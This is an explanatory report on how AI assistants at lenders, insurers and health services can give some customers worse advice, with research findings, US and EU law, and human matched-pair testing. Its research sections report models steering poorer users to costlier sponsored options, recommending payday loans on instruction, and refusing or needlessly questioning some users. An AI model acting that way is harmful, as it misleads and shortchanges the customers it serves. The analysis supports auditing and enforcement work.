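# Detecting an AI assistant that gives some customers worse advice: audits, access and enforcement in lending, insurance and clinical triage

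## How an assistant can advise some customers worse than others

Banks, insurers and health services now offer customers assistants built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. People ask these assistants whether to refinance a mortgage, which insurance plan to buy, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday. Many ask general-purpose chatbots the same questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 US adults, and 48% reported using an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

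An AI assistant can give one group of customers worse advice than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* describes a 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults in which three in four had some concern that financial companies' use of AI might treat people unfairly, and only 8% believed that current law protects them adequately. But an individual customer would find it hard to check whether this concern is justified.

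In an invented case, Claire and Rosa each owe $240,000 on a mortgage at 7%, with 25 years left to run. Their incomes, credit scores and house values match. Their lender is offering 6% over the same 25 years for $4,500 in closing costs, and both women ask the assistant in the lender's app whether to refinance. The assistant tells Claire that the new loan would cut her payment by about $150 a month, that she would recover the closing costs in 30 months, and that she should ask the lender to reduce its fees. It tells Rosa that refinancing can save money but has significant costs, that much depends on her circumstances, and that she may want to wait until her finances are more settled. Rosa waits, and each year of waiting adds about $1,800 to her payments.

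Nothing in Rosa's answer is false, and she has no better answer to compare it with. Claire is satisfied and has no reason to check. Even if the two compared screens, they could not tell why the answers differed, because language models generate text partly at random and Rosa might have got Claire's answer by asking again. In their test of the model GPT-5.2, Choukhmane and colleagues submitted identical requests five times each, and the recommended share of savings to hold in stocks varied between repeats with a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

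A *quality gap* is a difference in the quality of advice that groups of customers get when the facts that should matter are the same. The definition compares groups because a single pair of answers, like Claire's and Rosa's, is almost no evidence that an assistant advises some customers worse than others.

### The assistant as a stack

Claire and Rosa see a chat window. The assistant behind it is a stack of components, often from several suppliers.

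An assistant is built on a language model, which a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains on a huge amount of text. If that text pairs certain names or ways of speaking with certain kinds of advice, the model can reproduce the pairing in its answers.

The company's instructions come next, in a standing text (the "system prompt") that the software places ahead of every conversation. The lender's might require courtesy, limit the conversation to the lender's own products and forbid promises of approval. The model's developer may have added instructions too. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each party typically sees only its own contribution, while customers see none of the company's. The researchers also gave six commercial models the same demographic facts about 50 groups in two places, the system prompt and the user's message. All six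 models described the groups with more bias when the fact was in the system prompt. Their rankings of groups for scarce resources could also shift further. Those models are now old, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to current products. The mechanism still matters to an investigator, because typing "I am 70" into the chat window may not reproduce what happens when the lender's software copies a customer's age into the system prompt.

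Many company assistants also search a library of documents, such as rate sheets or clinical guidance, and add the best matches to the model's input. The results depend on how the customer words the question. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) found that all six search systems it tested ranked the right document lower when a health question was in African American Language than when it was in mainstream English. The dialect versions were synthetic rewrites, which probably inflated the gap by adding noise. A comparison of questions from real patients showed a gap about 1.7 times larger, but the two groups also asked about somewhat different things. In the mortgage case, if the search missed the lender's page on fee reductions, that would be enough to explain why Rosa never heard of them.

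Memory carries facts from earlier sessions into the present one, and a single stored line can introduce a user's identity. In its test requests, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) puts such a line before an otherwise identical medical question, giving the user's name as Tyrone or describing the user as a Black man. Rosa may have forgotten that she asked about an overdraft in March, but a note about it still goes into every conversation she has.

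Filters are separate programs that block or replace text they classify as unsafe. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) warns that they can wrongly flag content about marginalized groups. It cites early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool that rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Developers also train similar caution into the models. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a small older model, Llama-3-8B, refused 2.8% of the prompts in an entirely harmless set. An assistant could refuse to answer a customer who mentions Islam while asking about interest-free home finance, yet answer other borrowers.

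The remaining source of gaps is the interface, which includes the chat window, the voice line, the suggested questions and the button that summons a human. The interface can cause a gap even when the model has no fault, for instance if speech recognition on the phone line garbles some accents, or if the button for human help appears only in the English version.

Investigators often test only some of these layers. They query a model through its *API*, the programming interface that lets software send thousands of requests at a time without opening the company's app. An API test might show that the lender's underlying model answers customers like Claire and Rosa differently, but it would bypass the lender's own documents, memory, filters and interface, any of which could widen or close the gap.

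### Four causes

Rosa could have seen the same answer on her screen for any of four reasons, each needing a different fix. The model may have reacted to her identity, which it inferred from her name. It may have reacted to the way she writes. It may have inferred from her earlier conversations that she is short of money. Or the lender may have given the assistant instructions that work against her, perhaps because the lender earns more from a 7% loan than from a 6% one.

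To isolate the effect of identity, Choukhmane and colleagues asked survey respondents to write their own requests for financial advice, kept the 83% that did not reveal the writer's gender, and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the beginning, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The female label lowered the share of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended for diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single round of advice. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged. The researchers caution against reading much into that result, because developers' safeguards are designed to catch explicit statements such as "I am Black", and names or dialect might still have an effect.

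In the same experiment, what people wrote had a larger effect. When the label was the same, the recommended stock share was 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for requests written by men, about two-thirds of the combined difference. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategy, and women wrote more about debt and safe deposits. Some of the difference is a fair response to different questions, so it does not by itself mean that women got worse advice.

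Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, came closer to isolating the effect of the writing itself. They used a model to translate real Chinese-language requests into English at controlled levels of proficiency, then ran 5,000 of the results through 34 models. Poor organization and thin vocabulary carried over into the answers, but spelling mistakes mostly did not. Each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in overall answer quality on a five-point scale. These differences are small, though a weak writer is usually weak in several aspects at once. All the tasks involved writing or translation, so the size of the effect on mortgage or medical advice is an open question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small or older models answered fewer factual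 questions correctly when the wording followed the grammar of dialects such as Indian or Appalachian English, and that single features, such as a missing plural ending, could lower accuracy.

An assistant can infer a customer's means from context, such as an employer, a zip code or a stray email, even without a label or an unusual way of writing. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 of 13 models steered users who appeared wealthier toward costlier options on identical requests. The assistant may therefore still infer income after a company deletes that field from its customer file.

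Commercial instructions can also lead an assistant to advise some customers worse than others, even when they don't mention any group. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant with a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favoring certain sponsoring airlines. The assistant could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages implied high social status and 49% of those who seemed poorer. In a second experiment, where the user had already picked an unsponsored airline, some models raised the sponsored alternative more often with poorer users. Llama 4 Maverick, when reasoning step by step, did so with 53% of poorer users and 31% of richer ones.

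The researchers then had ten models talk to a user in serious financial trouble. They instructed each model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are notoriously expensive, where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten recommended the loans in at least 60% of conversations, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

A customer can sometimes undo this kind of steering. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones, in all twelve models tested. This defense helps only customers who know to use it, so it could create a gap between them and everyone else.

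### What counts as worse advice

Advice can be worse because it is wrong, as when a miscalculated break-even point puts a borrower off a good loan. It can be incomplete, like Rosa's answer, which left out the monthly saving. It can recommend a more expensive product than the customer needs. In medicine it can be less safe, sending someone with signs of a heart attack to a routine appointment. The assistant can also fail to give any advice. Outright refusals are easy to count, but a pointless question back to the customer can have the same effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that needless requests for clarification clustered in the conversations where users had stated an identity, and it treats those requests as equivalent to refusals.

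A difference in tone does not always make advice worse. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older models for career advice under eight identities, and neither model refused any of them. GPT-4 did hedge more with younger men than with older US-born women, by roughly one extra "might" or "perhaps" in every two answers. The test was exploratory, with 30 prompts and no correction for the many comparisons. On its own, that is a difference in style. A hedge on the one sentence that matters is harder to judge. If Claire reads "ask the lender to reduce its fees" and Rosa reads "you might consider, if appropriate, asking about fees", they have received the same information, but Rosa may be less likely to make the call. Whether her advice is worse depends on whether people act differently on the two wordings, which cannot be determined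 by counting hedging words.

Tailoring is the opposite problem, because a difference in advice can be correct. If Claire plans to sell her house in two years, she should not pay costs that take 30 months to recover. Sometimes the relevant fact is group membership. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example that a US employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored all group differences would do perfectly well on 32 of them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) treats consistent treatment where identity is irrelevant as complementary to recognizing difference where it is meaningful.

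The female label in the financial experiment falls somewhere between the two cases. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may have used gender as a signal for appetite for risk, which does differ between men and women on average. They also call it a coarse signal, and argue that an assistant should ideally tell the user when it makes this type of inference. That seems right, because an assistant can ask a woman how she feels about losses. If it lowers her stock share without asking, it bases her advice on the average for women.

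A wrong decision on an application is different from bad advice. When a lender turns down a loan, usually through a system other than the assistant, someone can review the application and the decision. Advice comes earlier and may leave the customer with only a chat history. The difficult case is a customer who asks whether she would qualify, reads "probably not", and never applies. The result for her is the same as a denial, but a review of the lender's decisions would not find her, so an investigator has to treat that answer as advice and test it.

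### What investigators need to establish

A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which a given law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute and generally does not include wealth. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. If the assistant gave Rosa a different answer only because her name suggested her ethnicity, that would most naturally be called disparate treatment. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. An assistant that gives worse advice to people who write hesitant English applies no rule about national origin, yet most of the harm would probably fall on immigrants. The statute determines what a claimant has to prove in either kind of case, and some statutes do not recognize disparate impact at all.

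The basic way to find either is the *paired test*, in which an investigator approaches the same provider twice, as two customers who match on everything relevant and differ in one trait. Claire and Rosa make a poor pair because they may differ in name, writing and history at once. The investigator would change one of these at a time and repeat the comparison until chance was an unlikely explanation for any difference in the advice.

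How much an investigation needs to establish depends on who is conducting it. An auditor, whether hired by the lender or working at a university, wants to know if a gap exists, how large it is and which layer produces it, because rewriting the system prompt will not fix a faulty document search. A regulator has to tie the gap to a particular company and rule, in the product the public used, and will want to know how many customers it reached. A plaintiff such as Rosa would need to show that she received the worse advice, that the reason was one the law forbids, and that it cost her money. She can work out the $150 a month from her mortgage statement, but for the rest she needs the answers that other customers received, which the lender holds.

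## What the law requires an investigator to prove

US statutes contain no general ban on giving some customers worse advice than others, so a customer has a claim only if the conversation falls under a law about credit, housing, insurance, health care or consumer protection. These laws protect different groups and require different proof, so an investigator should decide which one applies before designing a test.

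### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant in any part of a credit transaction because of age, sex, marital status, race, color, religion or national origin. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the Act's detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

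The Act covers advice to a customer who counts as an applicant, which includes anyone who has asked the creditor for credit or already has it. Rosa qualifies because she is asking her own lender about her mortgage. The official commentary on Regulation B extends the general ban to all dealings between an applicant and a creditor. But a customer with no loan who reads "probably not" and never applies is only a prospective applicant, so she has to rely on a separate ban on discouragement. For both bans, Regulation B also treats a business as a creditor if it regularly refers people to lenders. A loan-comparison site's assistant could therefore fall under the Act, while a general-purpose chatbot that refers nobody probably does not.

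Until July 2026, a claimant could win by proving either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Under Regulation B's "effects test", a practice with a disparate impact was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. A lender whose document search worked worse for questions in African American Language might have had to justify the search under that test.

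CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, 2026, removed the effects test for disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Neutral criteria now violate the Act only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of helping or harming people on that ground. The bureau applies its amendments only to later conduct, so an investigator should sort chat logs by date. For older logs, a lender can still argue that the Act never covered disparate impact.

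The CFPB's argument starts with the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this standard because it forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" a characteristic, words that the CFPB concludes do not refer to effects. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had based the effects test solely on congressional committee reports. The CFPB considers those reports too weak to make up for the lack of effects language in the statute.

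It also compares exemptions in the two statutes. The Fair Housing Act exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, which would be pointless unless using neutral factors could otherwise create liability. ECOA's exemptions cover only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status to establish the lender's legal remedies.

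The bureau also argues on policy grounds that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may adjust their decisions by race to even out the results, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that liability for effects may burden AI developers and users, and so hold back models that could widen access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The critics' strongest textual argument is that section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, has no phrase about consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. Section 805 forbids lenders to discriminate "because of" race and the other protected traits. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding, and that section 805 sits beside an exemption for appraisers that has no counterpart in ECOA. Critics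 also note that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that intent comes in degrees and includes even reckless disregard.

The section 805 point is hard to rebut because the two prohibitions are so alike. The bureau's description of the case law is better supported. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under ECOA, both with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that ECOA allows disparate impact claims without deciding the question. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

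For AI assistants, the practical objection may matter more than the textual one. Commenters told the bureau that disparate impact is most useful where intent is hard to prove, citing AI-driven credit models as an example. If an assistant gives worse answers to people who write hesitant English, there may be nobody whose intent an investigator could prove.

The rule does not settle what courts will do, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges interpret a statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency that administers it. A plaintiff can still plead disparate impact under ECOA in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, where a 1982 decision accepts it. But ECOA protects a lender that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, so the plaintiff might win the argument about the statute and still recover nothing.

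Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs filed the first in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026 (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that provide statistical analysis, software and other support for fair-lending compliance, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The plaintiffs argue that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact and to ban discouragement broadly. They also argue that the rule is arbitrary and challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

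The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, from the legal news service Law360, said it widened an "ongoing legal battle". The bureau wrote each part of the rule to survive without the others, so a court could restore the effects test and leave the new discouragement standard in place.

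### Discouragement before an application

Regulation B used to forbid any statement that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected characteristic, and its commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The 2026 rule covers only words and images that the lender directs at applicants or prospective applicants. These violate the rule only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

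Rosa's answer would not meet that standard, because nothing in it suggests that the lender disfavors people of her ethnicity. Claire's better answer does not help Rosa either, because under the new commentary, encouraging one group cannot discourage other people who were not the intended recipients. A commenter warned the CFPB that this would eliminate comparisons of how lenders treat different groups before they apply, which is the comparison a paired test of an assistant makes.

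Two of the bureau's examples of unlawful discouragement could still fit an assistant. In one, a lender tells a man who has said he is retired that he should not bother to apply. An assistant that answers "probably not" because a customer gave her age as 70 is close to this. The other is an interview script that discourages applications on a prohibited basis, and a system prompt works much like such a script. The bureau also gives examples of lawful statements, such as encouraging people to find financial literacy resources. This gives an assistant a lot of freedom to send some customers to a budgeting course and others to an application form.

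The bureau argues that the old standard had come to cover ordinary business decisions, such as where to open branches or advertise, and discouraged lenders from speaking freely. It concedes that some people may not apply for credit because of the change. Critics pointed out that these people will be missing from the mortgage denials that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act.

Industry groups asked the bureau to cover only statements that a lender actually knows are discouraging. The bureau refused and kept the words "or should know". An audit report can therefore become evidence of what a lender should have known, because a lender that has read that its assistant discourages retired customers can hardly argue that it had no reason to know.

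### Mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and state law

The Fair Housing Act now offers Rosa more than ECOA does. It covers loans secured by a home, including refinancing, and protects race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but not age or marital status. A Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulation forbids lenders, on any of these grounds, from giving a borrower information about loans that is inaccurate or different from what they give others. This describes a gap in the quality of advice more closely than anything in Regulation B does. The Act does not cover advice about credit cards or car loans unrelated to a home.

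Disparate impact claims also remain available here. A plaintiff has to identify a particular policy and show that it caused the disparity, and statistics alone are not enough. The lender can then argue that the policy serves a valid interest, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it too. For an assistant, the policy might be the choice of a model or a search tool, so it is important to test the layers of the product separately. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its regulation on discriminatory effects, which sets out these steps, and leave the standard to the courts. The Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the statute would still bind lower courts.

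State law can go further than either statute. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that civil rights protections in lending, housing and health care remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and mortgage lenders are suing to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is close to the CFPB's constitutional argument. If courts accept it, disparate-impact rules in other states will be vulnerable too.

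### Insurance

Insurance law in the United States is mostly state law. Most states ban "unfair discrimination", which in insurance means treating people differently when they present the same risk. An insurer may charge a 60-year-old more than a 30-year-old for life insurance, because the older customer is more likely to die during the policy, but it may not charge different rates to two 60-year-olds with the same life expectancy. Many states separately forbid insurers from using race or religion at all.

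These bans mainly concern premiums, benefits and policy terms. An assistant that explains a deductible well to one customer and badly to another changes none of these, so the bans don't fit the second customer's claim well. Laws against misrepresenting a policy fit it better, provided the explanation was false. If the assistant quotes one customer a higher price than another with the same risk, the ban on unfair discrimination applies directly, and a paired test with matched risk profiles is suitable evidence.

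Colorado has gone furthest, with a 2021 statute that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. The statute covers marketing as well as underwriting, pricing and claims, so it can apply to an assistant that recommends policies. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds what the underlying insurance practice reasonably justifies, but the insurer need not have intended to discriminate.

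A state regulation requires insurers to govern, document and test these systems. It has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car insurance and health plans since October 2025. In 2023, the state's insurance division also circulated a draft of a more exact test for life insurance underwriting. Insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, then tested further if approval rates differed by five percentage points between racial groups. That test can't be applied directly to advice, which has no approval rate. The statute also may not cover an assistant that sees only what the customer types, rather than one that looks up outside data such as a purchased consumer profile.

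### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. It covers nearly all hospitals and many clinics and health insurers. The law generally does not cover a company that sells a symptom checker directly to the public without federal funds, or a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about chest pain.

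In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 that bars providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decision-making. From May 2025 the rule also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. An assistant that sorts a hospital's patients by urgency fits the definition fairly well. One that only answers patients' questions is less certain to fit, but section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital that offers it.

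The duty to search for risky tools is harder to apply to language models than to the older kidney-function formula, which had an explicit term for race. A language model has no such term, but the patient's message may contain a name or dialect that can signal race. A hospital that checks only a list of input variables may therefore conclude that it has nothing to examine.

The rule also requires a qualified human translator to review any machine translation of text that is critical to a patient's rights or care. This requirement will be hard to meet for an assistant that gives instant triage advice in Spanish by translating its English answers.

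A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the decision did not concern the provision on decision tools. An executive order of April 2025 directs agencies to end disparate-impact liability wherever they can. Because federal policy is still changing, an investigator should check which text was in force on the date of each conversation.

Section 1557 is enforced through four older civil rights laws, so what a patient must prove depends on the protected characteristic involved. For race and national origin, the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limited private plaintiffs under the older law to claims of intentional discrimination. For disability, the CFPB notes that appeals courts disagree. The Sixth Circuit rejected disparate impact claims under the Rehabilitation Act in 2019, while the Ninth accepted them under a related statute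 in 2021. In *Cummings* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under these laws, so a patient whom an assistant wrongly told to wait until Monday, and who was frightened but recovered fully at no cost, would have little to claim.

### When a model reacts to a name and nobody intended it

Suppose an investigator shows that the lender's assistant gives worse refinancing advice to customers with Hispanic names when everything else is the same, and that nobody at the lender or the model's developer wanted this or knew about it. Rosa has a claim under ECOA if this is disparate treatment, but under the 2026 rule she has none if it is only disparate impact, unless a court rejects the bureau's reading.

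One answer is that this is disparate treatment, because the assistant treated her differently based on her ethnicity and the law does not require malice. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, disparate treatment is illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate. That sentence is in the commentary on the general ban, which the 2026 rule did not amend. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Johnson Controls* (1991), where it held that a battery maker had discriminated by sex when it excluded fertile women from work with lead, even though its motive was to protect unborn children. On this view, the test is whether a different name would have produced a different answer, and the lender is responsible for its assistant as it would be for a loan officer who was unaware of her own bias.

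The opposing answer is that *Johnson Controls* concerned an explicit policy about women, and the lender has no policy about ethnicity. A name is neutral text. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only as intentional proxies, and nobody here intended one. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A statistical association that a model absorbed from its training text looks more like something the old effects test covered than like a purpose. If courts called it disparate treatment, they would restore much of what the bureau removed.

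The first answer is stronger when the model receives the protected characteristic directly, for instance when the lender's software copies a customer's age or sex into the system prompt. That input is not neutral. The CFPB likewise says that a lender's inquiring about and considering an applicant's age or marital status "is not facially neutral". If the model receives a name instead, the investigator has more to prove. Testing many names would help show that the model responds to the ethnicity they signal, rather than to one unusual surname or an assumption about income. Discrimination based on dialect is harder still to prove, because a way of writing is not itself a protected characteristic.

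The answer may also change once the company has been told about the gap. Suppose the lender receives an audit that demonstrates the gap and keeps the assistant running for another year. Under *Feeney*, knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it. But the bureau argued, in explaining away the punitive damages clause, that reckless disregard is a form of intentional behavior, and a plaintiff could quote that against the lender. Investigators should therefore record when the company learned of the finding and what it did next.

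An investigator must also prove intentional discrimination under Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866 that forbids race discrimination in making contracts of every kind. It can therefore cover insurance policies and investment accounts that ECOA does not. It does not cover sex, so the lower stock recommendations that GPT-5.2 gave people labeled as women would not violate it, even if a brokerage had deployed the model.

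### Gaps by income or education

None of the federal statutes above prohibits discrimination based on low income or little schooling, so a model that steers customers by their apparent wealth may treat them badly without breaking any discrimination law. ECOA does protect people who receive public assistance, a narrower category. An assistant may violate the Act if it gives more cautious advice when a customer mentions disability benefits, but not if it does so in response to a salary of $28,000.

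Income and education correlate with race, age and disability. A plaintiff with a mortgage could therefore use the gap in advice as a starting point for a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act, or under state law where it allows such claims. She would also need data on how the practice affected the protected group, because a test that varied only income would not measure differences by race.

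Consumer protection law applies regardless of a customer's group membership. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception means a claim or omission that would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choice. Separate federal law applies similar standards to banks and other financial companies. It also bans abusive practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on the company to act in her interest.

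Rosa's case looks stronger under these laws than under the discouragement rule. Waiting costs her money, and she could not have avoided the loss by comparing answers she never saw. If the lender had advertised its assistant as impartial while instructing it to protect the income from 7% loans, a regulator could allege deception without knowing her ethnicity. The best evidence would be the system prompt and a record of what customers read and what it cost them.

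A regulator cannot simply relabel discrimination as unfairness. The CFPB tried this in its 2022 examination manual, and a federal court in Texas rejected the attempt in 2023. Customers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but they can sue under many state consumer protection laws. The FTC has also been working on a policy on personalized pricing, which raises the same issue of income. *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition* (Smith, 2026) reports that 27 organizations responded to the FTC's proposal by calling for an outright ban on setting prices from what companies know about individuals.

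| Law | Does it reach advice? | Whom it protects | What the claimant must show | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Yes for applicants and existing borrowers; narrowly for people who have not applied | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public assistance income, use of credit rights | Disparate treatment, or an intentional proxy | Paired tests that change one cue; system prompts; proof of what the lender knew |
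| Fair Housing Act | Yes, for home loans | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Disparate treatment, or a policy that causes an unjustified disparate impact | Paired tests; outcomes by group; tests of each layer |
| State insurance law | Mostly where advice affects price, benefits or terms, or is false | Customers with equal risk, plus groups that vary by state | Different treatment of equal risks, or misrepresentation | Quotes for matched risk profiles |
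| Colorado insurance statute | Probably, if the assistant uses outside consumer data | Race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and expression | A disproportionate outcome beyond what the insurance practice justifies | The insurer's own data and tests |
| Section 1557 | Yes, from federally funded providers and insurers | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | Intentional discrimination for private race claims; courts differ on disability | Matched symptom descriptions; clinical review of urgency |
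| Unfairness and deception law | Yes, in most consumer markets | Everyone | Substantial unavoidable injury, or a misleading claim that matters | Chat logs, instructions, advertising, financial loss |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies before anyone has proved harm. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients or prioritizing emergency calls. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, build in logging and prepare technical documentation that authorities can demand. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices.

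Many advice assistants will fall outside the list. An assistant that explains how refinancing works is not evaluating creditworthiness, but one that tells a customer whether she would qualify may be. Car and home insurance are not on the list. An assistant that helps people decide whether to see a doctor next week is not an emergency triage system, but it may count as a medical device and be high-risk for that reason.

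EU equality law is older and in one respect more useful to a customer. It forbids indirect discrimination (the European counterpart of disparate impact) by ethnic origin and sex in access to goods and services, whether or not the discrimination is intended. If Rosa lived in Madrid, she could argue that a neutral practice put people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. If she then produced facts that pointed to discrimination, the lender would have to justify the practice, even if nobody had meant the assistant to react to her name.

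## Paired testing with people

Rosa cannot see what the assistant tells other customers. People asking landlords about apartments or bankers about loans had the same problem long before chatbots, and investigators solved it by sending *testers*, people who pose as customers to record how they are treated. A matched-pair test is a paired test that two testers carry out in person. HUD has sponsored national studies of this kind since the late 1970s, and most of what researchers have learned from them, including how such tests can mislead, also applies to AI assistants.

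### How a matched-pair test works

The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes the procedure in unusual detail. In 2023 the bureau and the Department of Justice sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask large banks about credit for a small business. The agencies ran 50 tests, half in Fairfax County, Virginia, and half in Nassau County, New York.

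The organizers picked branches at random from 23 banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and tested each branch only once so that staff would not detect the testing. Most of the 18 testers had done this work before. The two testers in each pair were of the same sex, so that sex could not explain a difference in how they were treated.

Every tester then learned a profile of an invented business and its owner. The businesses were less than five years old, with fewer than ten employees and annual revenue of $100,000 to $400,000. The owners typically had credit scores above 700 and wanted to borrow less than $100,000. Profiles within a pair were close but not identical, because a banker who heard the same story twice might become suspicious. The organizers made the Black tester's finances slightly better, so that the differences between profiles could not explain worse treatment of the Black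 tester.

Training included role-play, a video of a real visit and a practice visit to a branch outside the study. The two testers in a pair then visited the same branch several days apart. Both said they wanted to expand the business and asked about a loan or a line of credit. They secretly recorded the conversations, which is legal in both states if one party consents. Right after the visit, each tester filled in an online form with more than 70 questions, such as whether the banker had offered an application and which products had come up. A coordinator reviewed every test.

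The last step is to compare the two reports. Neither tester should know how the other was treated, and whoever scores the conversations should ideally not know which tester is which. The CFPB's design achieved this only partly, because testers scored their own visits. The recordings made it possible to check what the banker said, but not how welcome a tester felt.

Tests of lenders usually stop before an application, partly because lying on a loan application to a federally insured bank is a crime. This matters little when testing advice, because the advice comes before the application.

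### What the bankers did

Most testers of both races felt encouraged to apply. The bureau scored each visit from 0 to 16 by counting encouraging acts, such as offering help with an application, and subtracting discouraging ones. White testers averaged 9.56 and Black testers 8.80. Bankers brought up products the tester had not requested, such as a business credit card or a loan secured on the tester's home, in 59% of visits by Black testers and 39% of visits by white testers. The amount of financial information bankers asked for did not differ significantly by the tester's race, nor did simple courtesies such as a greeting.

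Treatment within a single pair could differ much more. One banker told a Black tester that his business was too small for any of the bank's small business loans, but encouraged the white tester, whose business was the same size, to apply for a line of credit.

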